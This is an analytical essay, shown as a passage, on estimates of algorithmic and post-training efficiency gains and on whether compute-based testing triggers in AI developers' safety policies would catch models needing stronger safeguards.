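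Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a yearly efficiency gain of 2.7x (1.8x to 6.3x). Extended from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies that better methods were equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute. They warned that they saw no gain that large anywhere in their data, and that they could not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text. They also estimated that growth in compute contributed more than better methods over the period.

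The fit assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. Whitfill (2025) explains in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this can bias the result, because developers choose how much data to use after seeing how well their methods work. If those with the best methods use less data, the fit underestimates the effect of data and overestimates the effect of time. Controlled experiments put β at about 0.37, while the 2024 fit put it at about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress has β in its denominator, so as a first pass Whitfill suggests that the fit may overstate the rate by a factor of nine. If that applied to the whole estimate, 2.7x a year would shrink to about 1.1x.

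The estimated rate could also be too low, because the companies with the best methods may also have the largest datasets. In a simulation where the true rate was 45% a year, a moderate positive correlation between method quality and dataset size produced an estimate of 16.5%, and an equally strong negative correlation produced one of 93%. The correlation in the real data is unknown.

### Comparing models that reach the same score

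A simpler method is to pick a benchmark score and measure how quickly the least compute any model has used to reach it falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) does this for models from 2023 to 2025. The median rate across score levels was 16x a year, and a weighted average was 60x. The post's overall forecast for the following year was about 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

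Comparing the training compute of models with similar scores over time avoids assumptions about the shape of the scaling law, but each trend line rests on a handful of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, scored about the same and used about a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that extrapolating from this pair would imply an efficiency gain of 5¹² per year, or about 240 million-fold.

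The estimated rate of progress also depends heavily on the target score. For image classifiers, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that the compute needed halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and about every three weeks for 88% accuracy.

The comparison also mixes several kinds of progress. A distilled model looks extremely efficient because its compute count usually leaves out the training of the larger "teacher" model it learned from. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Because distillation needs an already trained teacher, it can help a company catch up with the best models much more easily than it can help anyone surpass them. Developers also tune their models for popular benchmarks. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* found 16x to 26x plausible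 for the decline in compute needed to reach a given benchmark score, but too high for catching up in general, and also thought 3x was too low.

Catching up is the right thing to measure for estimating how soon a smaller company could match today's best model while staying below a legal threshold. It is less useful to a leading developer deciding when to test its next model, because that developer has no better model to match.

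### The newest estimates

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the two approaches in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single capability scale. To estimate how much capability rises with compute, they used the Llama models, because each Llama family shares one training recipe across several sizes. They attributed the capability gains that compute could not explain to better methods.

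The central estimate was 6x a year, but it depends heavily on which model family is used to estimate the effect of compute. The first Llama models imply about 5x, Llama 2 4x, and Llama 3.1 20x. The full range was 1x to 50x.

In February 2026, Epoch AI reviewed this literature and gave a best guess of 10x a year for efficiency gains, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. That guess includes post-training, so it is a rough upper bound on what pretraining alone contributes. In one of Epoch AI's examples, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, although both used the same amount of training compute. From this and the scores of other GPT models, Epoch AI calculates a gain of 2x to 5x a year.

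The most recent pooled figure is lower, at about 2.5x a year, with a range of 1.5x to 7.5x. Tadepalli (2026) published it in October in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combining four estimates. The main one measures how fast the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score falls, and the other three concern training. *The Price of Progress* (2025) put the gain in running models at about 3x a year after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition. This doesn't confirm the 3x figure for training, because a company can distill an expensive model into one that is cheap to run without making the expensive model cheaper to train.

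Steven Byrnes is more sceptical in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026. He thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm, excluding the Transformer (the network design behind modern language models), have probably made training less than 10x more efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year. Amodei had guessed in 2025 that the total gain was around 4x a year. Byrnes suspects some double-counting. If a company adds chips, finds that they sit idle more often, and then writes software to keep them busy, its engineers might record a software gain where an outsider would see only more compute. Byrnes says he has no experience training language models.

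Byrnes checks his view against nanochat, a small model that matched GPT-2 seven years later at about 1/600 of the cost. He guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, engineering optimizations 2.5 and better data 8. The factors other than hardware multiply to 100x over seven years, or 1.9x a year.

### Better data or better algorithms

Data accounts for the largest share of the software gains in that breakdown. Beren Millidge had already argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most algorithmic progress comes from better data. Older models such as Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages, while newer ones such as Qwen3 learned from large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions aimed at the skills that benchmarks test.

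An experiment from September 2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, supports this for small models. The experimenters took a public training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models with different combinations of recipe and dataset, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

Over the six years to 2025, better data cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score by 12x, and better model recipes cut it by 3.7x. Together they cut it by about 1.57x a year, or 15x over the whole period, well below the 44x product of the two separate gains.

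A FLOP count misses gains from both data filtering and model design, but the distinction between them matters when we extrapolate to larger models. The experimenters thought that careful filtering might help large models less, since they have enough capacity to absorb poor text, while some changes to model design help mainly by keeping very large runs stable.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

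In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which inventions produced the 22,000x. They replaced the improvements in a small modern Transformer with older versions, one at a time, testing activation functions, ways of encoding word order, normalization, learning-rate schedules and optimizers. Most of these changes saved less than 2x. A model with all of them, including the move to the Transformer, needed 7.9x less compute than an LSTM, the older design that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7x.

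Adding published estimates for changes the study did not test, such as better data and tokenizers, brought the total to about 76x, leaving a gap of roughly 290x.

To explain it, they trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The part of the loss that training can remove fell in proportion to C^(−0.093) for the Transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, where C is training compute. These exponents imply that the Transformer's advantage grows as about the 0.28 power of the LSTM's compute (1 − 0.067/0.093 is 0.28), so each tenfold increase in that compute nearly doubles the advantage. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9x at a fairly high loss to 29x at a lower one. Replacing the Transformer's other modern parts with older ones barely changed its exponent.

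The second gain that depended on scale came from dividing compute differently between model size and training data. Under the 2020 Kaplan scaling rule, developers put most of their extra compute into larger models. The 2022 Chinchilla rule is to increase parameters and data in equal proportion, which saves more compute as training runs get larger.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the effects of the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023. At that scale, the Transformer contributed a 352x efficiency gain, the Chinchilla rule 3.7x and everything else 2.6x, which multiply to about 3,360x. The first two gains depend on scale and make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. The average rate is 2.1x a year, but much of that came from using these two inventions at ever larger scales.

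The extrapolation is fragile because changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% moves the total from 485x to 35,860x, even when the curve still passes through the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI objects that the experiments were about five orders of magnitude smaller than the runs they are meant to explain. It adds that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and that better data explains this more easily than scale does.

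Other evidence on whether efficiency gains depend on scale is mixed. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* studied a public contest to train a GPT-2-sized model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Efficiency improved by about 1.6x a year from 2019 to 2026, or 2.2x with a rough allowance for data. The contest's improvements worked about as well at 1.5 billion parameters as at 124 million. By contrast, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites research in which mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, save more as compute grows.

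The finding means that progress has been slow for very small developers, which is reassuring about hobbyists. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better algorithms may have yielded only a 20x gain, less than the 32x they attribute to better hardware. But 10¹⁶ FLOP is ten billion times below California's threshold, so we can infer little from this estimate about a well-funded company just under a legal limit. A startup that trains with 10²⁵ FLOP is already far above the scale at which they found the 3,360x gain, so it gets the full benefit of both inventions.

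It also makes effective compute depend on the choice of baseline. If a developer used LSTMs as its baseline, the exponents above imply that a Transformer's effective compute would quadruple when its actual compute rose only 2.7x. With a similar Transformer as the baseline, actual compute would have to rise 4x. Two companies with the same models and the same fourfold rule could therefore test at different times.

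### How fast a fixed limit erodes

If efficiency improves by 3x a year, performance that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need 10²⁶ / 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in three years. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, the run's cost would fall from $70 million to $2.6 million, even if chips got no cheaper.

For a testing trigger, growth in hardware matters too. If training compute grows by a factor of h per year and efficiency by a factor of g, effective compute reaches m times its starting level after

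t = ln(m) / ln(h × g) years.

If hardware spending and the price of compute stay flat, training compute doesn't grow (h = 1). A trigger set at a fourfold increase in effective compute then goes off after about 15 months, while one based on raw FLOP never goes off. If training compute also grows by 3x a year, the effective-compute trigger goes off after about 7.6 months and the raw-FLOP trigger after about 15.

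The table replaces the illustrative 3x with the published rates. The last column uses growth in training compute of 4.1x a year, which Gundlach and colleagues cite as the historical rate for notable models. Recent spending is consistent with a similar rate. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that spending on compute was growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI, though that includes compute for running models.

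| Source of the rate | Yearly gain | FLOP needed after three years for what takes 10²⁶ now | Months to 4x effective compute, flat training compute | Months to 4x, training compute growing 4.1x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, small models | 1.57x | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 37 | 8.9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.1x | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 22 | 7.7 |
| Tadepalli, pooled | 2.5x | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 18 | 7.1 |
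| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7x | 5.1 × 10²⁴ | 17 | 6.9 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6x | 4.6 × 10²³ | 9.3 | 5.2 |
| Epoch AI, with post-training | 10x | 1.0 × 10²³ | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| MIRI, catching up | 20x | 1.3 × 10²² | 5.6 | 3.8 |

The disagreement matters far more for fixed limits than for triggers. After three years, the highest and lowest estimates of the compute needed differ by a factor of about 2,000. While training compute keeps growing, the time to a fourfold rise in effective compute ranges only from about four to nine months, because that growth accounts for much of the rise.

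Even at the lowest rate in the last column, effective compute would rise 6.2x by the time raw compute reached a fourfold trigger, exceeding Anthropic's original sixfold buffer.

### If training compute stops growing

The column for flat training compute is the least certain, because most of these rates come from years when compute was growing quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the problem with an extreme case, which it does not think describes the real world:

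capability = min(A, T) × T

Here T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. If both are 10, capability is 100. Doubling A alone leaves capability at 100, because there is not enough compute to use the better algorithms. Doubling both raises capability to 400.

If T grows by 3x a year and A stays ahead of it, capability grows by 9x a year, just as it would if compute and efficiency each contributed an independent 3x. A fourfold trigger goes off after 7.6 months in both cases, so past data might not distinguish them. If compute then stops growing, the trigger would go off after 15 months if efficiency gains are independent of scale, and never if they require more scale.

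The small experiments and the comparison of gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 show real improvement at fixed compute, which supports the direction of OpenAI's argument. It is less clear whether pretraining alone can produce a *dramatic* increase. At 1.57x a year, a fourfold gain takes about three years, long enough for a calendar rule to catch it.

Whether efficiency gains depend on scale also affects proposals to cap training runs. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would limit runs to 10²⁴ FLOP and restrict research on algorithms, partly on the expectation that the compute needed for a given capability would fall by 3x a year. If most gains need scale, the cap would stay effective for longer and the case for restricting research would be weaker.

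### Why the largest runs still deserve attention first

Developers with the most compute can also use efficiency gains that work at every scale. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes two effects of better efficiency. More developers can reach a given level of performance, and each developer can reach higher performance with its existing budget. In the paper's model, the largest investor reaches a new capability first, and others follow as efficiency improves further.

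A threshold that covers only the largest runs can therefore give early warning of a dangerous ability, but only until smaller developers can reach it too. A developer with the same methods as the leader and a tenth of its compute would reach the leader's current level in about five years if pretraining efficiency grows 1.57x a year, two years at 3x, and one year at 10x. Regulators would have that long to test the leading models and decide whether to lower the threshold. If the efficiency gains depend on scale, they would have longer.

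This order can break down when methods are secret. A company that finds a tenfold efficiency improvement and keeps it secret could immediately match the leader with a tenth of the compute, and a regulator that watched only the largest runs would have no warning.

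## How much capability is added after pretraining

GPT-5 did better than its predecessor GPT-4.5 at many tasks, such as coding and search, yet OpenAI very likely used less compute to train it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to new post-training methods, which OpenAI applied to a smaller model. GPT-5 would not have set off a trigger based on growth in raw training compute.

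### Measuring improvements in units of compute

It is hard to compare a web browser that helps a model answer factual questions with a prompt that helps it do arithmetic. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put such improvements on one scale by asking how much extra training compute would have had the same effect. They called the answer the compute-equivalent gain, and calculated it in four steps:

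1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C.
2. Measure its score again with the improvement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute a model without the improvement would need to reach the second score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP solves 40% of a set of problems alone and 55% with a calculator, and reaching 55% without the calculator would take 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, then the calculator improves performance on these problems as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would.

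Davidson and colleagues used scores from other researchers' papers instead of running their own experiments, so they could often give only a lower bound on each gain in terms of training compute. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. Most of the improvements they studied were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and the fine-tuning usually used less than 1% of the original training compute.

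| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Added training, as a share of the original | Compute per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | More than 20x on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | 1x |
| Prompting a model to reason step by step | More than 9x on many benchmarks | None | 10x |
| LATS, software that runs a model as an agent | More than 10x on a coding benchmark | None | About 80x |
| A second model picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26x on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200x |
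| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5x in science, more than 67x in mathematics | 10% | 1x |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10x on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | 1x |
| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | More than 3,900x at following instructions, none on many other language tasks | 0.31% | 1x |

The largest estimates are the least trustworthy, because a gain can look enormous when extra training compute does little for that particular task, and because researchers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their method does best. One fit gave a gain of 1,200,000x for cleaned data combined with majority voting, which Davidson and colleagues themselves considered implausible. They also found smaller gains from step-by-step reasoning when they used data from newer models.

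We also can't multiply the rows together. The developers of the coding model AlphaCode added six improvements to a small version of it, one after another. Only three raised the share of problems it solved, although the full set still gave a gain of about 6x. *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements* later tried to predict such gains, but concluded that the data were insufficient and recommended experiments on benchmarks closer to dangerous capabilities.

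That recommendation matters because a gain in one narrow area can be important on its own. A developer worried about chemical weapons, for example, would care a great deal about a 10x gain in chemistry, even if the model's writing stayed the same.

### What the improvements cost and where the compute appears

Fine-tuning is the easiest improvement to miss in a compute count. In one experiment that Davidson and colleagues describe, coding models wrote their own puzzles and solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned them on the solutions that ran correctly. This used about 0.04% of the original training compute, yet it improved the smallest model more than switching to a model trained with 22 times as much compute. Companies still improve released models through fine-tuning, as DeepSeek did with V4-Flash, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*.

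Tools and agent software can make a model more capable without further training. With LATS, which has a model try several courses of action and learn from the failures, GPT-3.5 outscored a simply prompted GPT-4 at coding, despite having roughly a tenth of the training compute. LATS increased computation per problem 80-fold, which a count of inference compute would include. But no such count includes the work some tools do. For example, another team connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment, and the resulting agent could plan and carry out chemical syntheses. No language model, however large, could carry them out without the equipment, so the compute-equivalent gain is undefined.

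Letting a model reason longer or make repeated attempts can also raise its capability without adding training compute. A 300-million-parameter version of AlphaCode that generated a million candidate programs per problem beat a 9-billion-parameter version that generated a thousand, although the larger one had about 100 times the training compute. Repeated attempts help most when there is a way to pick out the good ones, such as a test that a program must pass. Someone who wants a working exploit for a software flaw can check each attempt by running it, but checking a hundred protocols for growing a pathogen is much harder.

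In distillation, a model learns from another model's outputs, so most of the computation is counted toward the other model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists only 5,000 chip-hours of post-training out of 2.788 million for the whole run. But DeepSeek-V3 learned some of its reasoning from models in the R1 series, and the 5,000 hours don't include the reinforcement learning that made those models good at reasoning. Similarly, *It's All Training* (2026) reports that generating the final version of a synthetic training corpus took about 4.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. That figure excludes the calls to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the much larger model that wrote the first training examples for the corpus's text generators.

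Distillation can also combine several models of the same size. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek used large amounts of reinforcement learning to train separate specialists from one base model, in areas such as mathematics and programming. The specialists then produced training data for the final model, which nearly matched each specialist in that specialist's field. DeepSeek used a similar two-stage process for V4. A company that counted only the final model's own training would leave out the training of the specialists.

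### What reasoning training added

Davidson and colleagues' work predates the most important post-training method of the following years, the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. In this training, a model attempts many problems and an automatic check rewards correct answers.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, using a curve fitted to OpenAI models' pretraining compute and benchmark scores. The estimate was about 9x on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Estimates for other benchmarks and for Anthropic's models ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central value of about 10x. The reasoning models probably needed less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built from.

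These estimates rely on guesses about which model came from which. For example, Epoch AI assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training, which Anthropic had only hinted at. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and creative writing was among the areas that gained little. Mathematics and programming gained most, probably because a computer can check the answers. But in most cases scores rose by more than five percentage points, so reasoning training helped with a much wider range of tasks than most of the improvements in the 2023 study.

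Progress at the frontier also sped up around this time. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the pace at about 8 points a year on Epoch's capability index before April 2024 and about 15 afterward. The timing fits the spread of reinforcement learning but doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the speedup.

Epoch AI estimated that training and longer thinking contributed roughly equally to the gain, which would make each worth about 3x. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used the same data on Claude but attributed most of the gain to longer thinking. The estimates differ partly because Ord compared the models at equal output lengths. Even without its extended thinking mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor, so Epoch AI's figure for training includes some benefit from longer answers.

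The split between gains from reinforcement learning itself and gains from longer reasoning matters less for a testing trigger than it might seem. Ord agrees that reinforcement learning enabled models to make good use of much longer reasoning, about 30 times as long in one example. Both gains therefore become available when training finishes, even though the training cost has risen by perhaps 1%.

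Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or only makes existing ones reliable. The evidence for the second view, summarized in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), is that trained models often solve more problems than the original model when both get a few attempts, but no more when both get a great many. If that were always true, testers could find a dangerous ability early by giving the pretrained model enough attempts.

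For light training, the evidence supports the view that post-training only draws out abilities a model already has. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), most of the early change was in how a model formatted its answers, but 2,000 further training steps raised its accuracy from 30% to 41%. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that post-training produced real improvements in reasoning only if pretraining had supplied the basic skills. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) predicts that the view will hold for light recipes, but not for the compute-intensive ones behind frontier models.

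Pretraining results help predict a model's capability after post-training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained small language models on chess games, then on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, pretraining loss predicted final performance well. A developer that had measured this relationship for a dangerous skill could forecast the effect of planned post-training before starting it. But the forecast would be based on a known training method, and would be too low if a new method worked better.

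### A 9x gain against a 1.5x margin

In the worst case under Anthropic's 2023 protocol, a model tested just below the warning level and then grew almost fourfold by the next test, which left a margin of 1.5x. Compute-equivalent gain is in the same units, so we can compare it with this margin if we assume that the gain applies to the dangerous ability and that testers weren't already using the new method.

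Suppose the whole 9x gain from o1's reasoning training arrives the day after a test. The dangerous level is six times the warning level, so a model that was just below the warning level would pass the dangerous level with no additional pretraining. If we count only the part of the gain that Epoch AI attributes to training, about 3x, the model would reach the dangerous level once pretraining had doubled its effective compute. The next compute-based test would not come until effective compute had quadrupled.

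Improvements usually arrive more gradually. If post-training improves a model by a factor of g per year at a steady rate, it uses up the 1.5x margin after

t = 12 × ln(1.5) / ln(g) months.

This takes 4.4 months at Anthropic's informal estimate of 3x a year, so a test every three months comes in time. At 9x a year, it takes 2.2 months, and the test comes too late. The break-even rate is about 5x a year for a three-month interval, and would be only 2.25x for the six-month interval that Anthropic adopted later if the company had kept the same buffer.

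Ord estimates that a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute has about the same effect as a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute. At that rate, a 3.4-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute has the same effect as a 1.5-fold increase in pretraining compute, which is the whole margin. Epoch AI mentions an estimate that developers could scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months, which would use up the margin in about nine weeks. So the margin looks too small even on Ord's rather pessimistic view of how well reinforcement learning scales. Epoch AI was more optimistic in 2025, writing that tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. In that case the margin would be gone in about three weeks.

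The worst case is unusual, though. At the growth rates Anthropic assumed in 2025, effective compute from pretraining rises only about 1.9-fold in three months. At that average rate, the sixfold buffer would leave room for a post-training gain of about 3.2x between tests. A 9x gain would fit easily if it were spread over a year, but not if it came within three months, and a single discovery such as reasoning training could plausibly produce one that fast.

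Whether Anthropic's compute trigger would have detected such a 9x gain depends on the measure used. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers instead of accurate text prediction, so a model's reasoning can improve without its test-set loss falling. A trigger based on coding and science scores would have detected the gain immediately, provided someone ran those tests on the post-trained model.

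### Scale in another part of training

Early reasoning models were cheap to make because developers had previously spent very little on reinforcement learning. Until recently, pretraining typically used about 100 times as much compute as post-training. In an illustration from Epoch AI, a developer could get the same performance from $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of reasoning training as from $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of ordinary post-training.

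Post-training now takes a larger share of compute in the most intensive training runs. The textbook on reinforcement learning puts the share at about 5% for DeepSeek-R1, and DeepSeek gave V3.2 a post-training budget of more than 10% of its pretraining cost. Ord points to a chart from xAI suggesting that Grok 4 used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. The coding company Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from that base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reports that Cursor's own training made up 85% of the total compute for Composer 2's successor.

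| Model | Later training compared with the original pretraining |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.2% |
| EngGPT2 | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | More than 10% |
| Grok 4 | About equal |
| Composer 2 | About 3 times as much |
| Composer 2.5 | Almost 6 times as much |

The rows are not perfectly comparable. Cursor's share includes further pretraining on code, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* explains, and some figures are in chip-hours while others are in cost or compute. Not every developer devotes a large share of training to post-training. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a recent model that used about 4,000 of its 250,000 chip-hours for it.

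These figures weaken OpenAI's 2023 argument in one respect, because counting all training compute would now capture much of the growth that counting only pretraining compute misses.

How well that count works as a trigger depends on how much compute reinforcement learning uses at the start, relative to pretraining. If it starts at 1% of pretraining, it has to grow about 300-fold before total training compute quadruples. By Ord's exchange rate, the model would by then have gained the equivalent of 6.7x from reinforcement learning alone, which is more than Anthropic's buffer. If reinforcement learning already equals pretraining, it has to grow only sevenfold to quadruple the total, and the gain would be about 1.9x. So a fourfold trigger on total training compute would have failed for the first reasoning models but might work much better now. The trigger would still come too late if each increase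 in reinforcement learning helps as much as Epoch AI thought in 2025, because a sevenfold increase would then be worth at least 7x.

In November 2025 Ord expected one or two more jumps in reasoning before reinforcement learning became too expensive to scale. If reinforcement learning already costs as much as pretraining, increasing it another tenfold raises the total training cost 5.5-fold. Ord's estimate rests mostly on OpenAI's published curves for mathematics, and better training problems or algorithms could produce larger gains for the same compute. A theoretical study, *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), also gives some reason to doubt that reinforcement learning will displace pretraining entirely. In its simplified model, the best share for reinforcement learning first rises with the total budget and then falls, while pretraining always receives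 the largest share.

### What a fuller count would have to include

To count all training compute, a developer would first have to decide what counts as training. Most of the work in reinforcement learning is running the model to produce attempts. In the second reinforcement learning stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), this took over 80% of the time. Other models may grade the attempts, which also uses compute. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm (2026) recommends reporting total compute along with the amounts used for generating attempts, updating the model and scoring.

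Some developers already track compute carefully. In *Thomson* (2026), the developer followed EU guidelines and separately counted the 32 chips that graded answers throughout each reinforcement learning stage. Post-training's share of compute also depends on the unit. It took about 1.6% of EngGPT2's chip-hours but only 0.6% of its FLOP, because chips did fewer useful operations per second at that stage. A trigger should therefore specify either FLOP or chip-hours and use that unit consistently.

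Compute is harder to count when a company trains a small model on a large one's answers. The company could add just the compute used to generate the answers, or all the compute used to train the large model. The first choice makes distillation appear to use almost no compute. The second would make even a tiny model count as a frontier model, and would count the large model's training compute again for every model distilled from it. I think the first is better for measuring growth, with a separate rule that any model distilled from a dangerous one must be tested regardless of its own compute.

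Even a perfect count of training compute would miss the effects of tools and longer reasoning. Total inference compute wouldn't help much, because it rises whenever a company gains customers, and a popular model isn't necessarily more dangerous. The relevant quantity is the compute a user can apply to one task. Ord cites two estimates that a thousandfold increase in inference compute gives about the same improvement as a hundredfold increase in training compute. If the same relationship applies to small increases, using 1.8 times as much compute per task would be equivalent to a 1.5-fold increase in training compute, enough to use up Anthropic's worst-case margin.

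A developer could in principle use an exchange rate like this one to combine training and inference compute into a single number. But the rate varies by task, and may be high for mathematics and close to zero for creative writing. To find the rate for a dangerous ability, the developer has to measure that ability at several levels of inference compute, which means already running the tests that the trigger was supposed to prompt. It makes more sense to run the tests with as much inference compute as a serious attacker could afford, and to repeat them when that amount rises substantially.

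A fuller count of compute is useful for reinforcement learning, which uses a large amount that the developer has to plan for in advance. It helps little with new tools or with fine-tuning that needs little compute.

### Improvements by people outside the company

All these repairs assume that the original developer makes the improvements. Once a model is available, customers can write new agent software for it, and anyone with the weights can train it further. Davidson and colleagues argued that this makes post-training unusually hard to govern, because rules about large training runs apply to the few organizations that can afford such runs, while a much larger group can afford a run that costs 0.01% as much.

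Composer 2, which Cursor built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, is a large example. Cursor's training raised the total compute to about four times that used for Kimi K2.5, an increase at which Anthropic's old rule would have required a test. But Moonshot's own compute count would not have changed. Cursor confirmed which model it had used only after users noticed references to Kimi and asked.

Anthropic's 2023 policy partly anticipated this by classifying a model according to what it could do after post-training worth up to 1% of its training cost. That limit would cover most of the fine-tuning methods in the 2023 study, but not reinforcement learning on the scale of DeepSeek-R1's, at 5%, or Cursor's, which was higher still. The limit is reasonable if a thief with a modest budget obtains the weights, but too low if a well-funded company or government does.

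A developer that keeps the weights private has more options. Davidson and colleagues suggest that it test with the best available enhancements, treat the results as a lower bound and leave a buffer for later improvements. It can also monitor how customers use the model and block any dangerous applications it finds. A developer that releases the weights can still retest the model as methods improve, but it can't take back downloaded copies if it discovers a dangerous ability.

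## Whether the triggers caught the models that mattered

A good trigger prompts full testing before the release of any model that needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI have published enough about their releases since 2024 to compare the triggers on this point, although they rarely say how much compute they used.

### A better model below the fourfold line

In June 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was more capable than Claude 3 Opus, its previous best model, and also faster and cheaper to run. The *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* describes a test in which models had to fix bugs or add features in open-source software. The new model solved 64% of the problems, Claude 3 Opus 38%, and Claude 3 Sonnet, the earlier model of the same class, 21%. The gains over Claude 3 Opus were smaller on the hard science questions of GPQA Diamond (from 50% to 59%) and on the broad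 MMLU exam (from 88% to 90%).

Despite these gains, effective compute had risen less than fourfold since Claude 3 Opus, the last model to go through Anthropic's full testing protocol. Raw compute couldn't have risen fourfold either, unless Anthropic's methods had become less efficient. So neither kind of compute trigger required new tests.

Anthropic tested the model anyway, because it had promised governments it would run targeted tests before any major release and wanted to improve its methods before more capable models arrived. Its staff tested whether the model could help with weapons or hacking, or work autonomously, and the UK's AI Safety Institute tested a near-final version. The model was better than Claude 3 Opus in these areas but was below every warning level, so Anthropic kept it at ASL-2.

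This case fits OpenAI's argument, because a model became much better at a skill that matters for autonomy without setting off a trigger based on effective compute. One can defend the trigger, since the model turned out not to need new safeguards, but Anthropic knew that only because it had run tests the trigger didn't require. Anthropic's three-month rule would have been more useful here, because Claude 3 Opus had come out in March.

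### Why Claude Opus 4 received stronger protections

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model that Anthropic deployed with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic had concluded a few months earlier that Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't need them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company started to put them in place anyway because it thought its upcoming models were increasingly likely to reach the threshold. It then activated the protections for Opus 4 without having determined whether the model required them.

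Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) covers both Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that stayed at ASL-2. Anthropic tested several versions of each during training, including some without safety training, and gave the decision-makers every version's scores. In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The average score was 25% for participants with only basic internet resources, 42% for those who also had Sonnet 4, and 63% for those with Opus 4. Anthropic put the uplift at 1.70x for Sonnet 4 and 2.53x for Opus 4, compared with 1.53x for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

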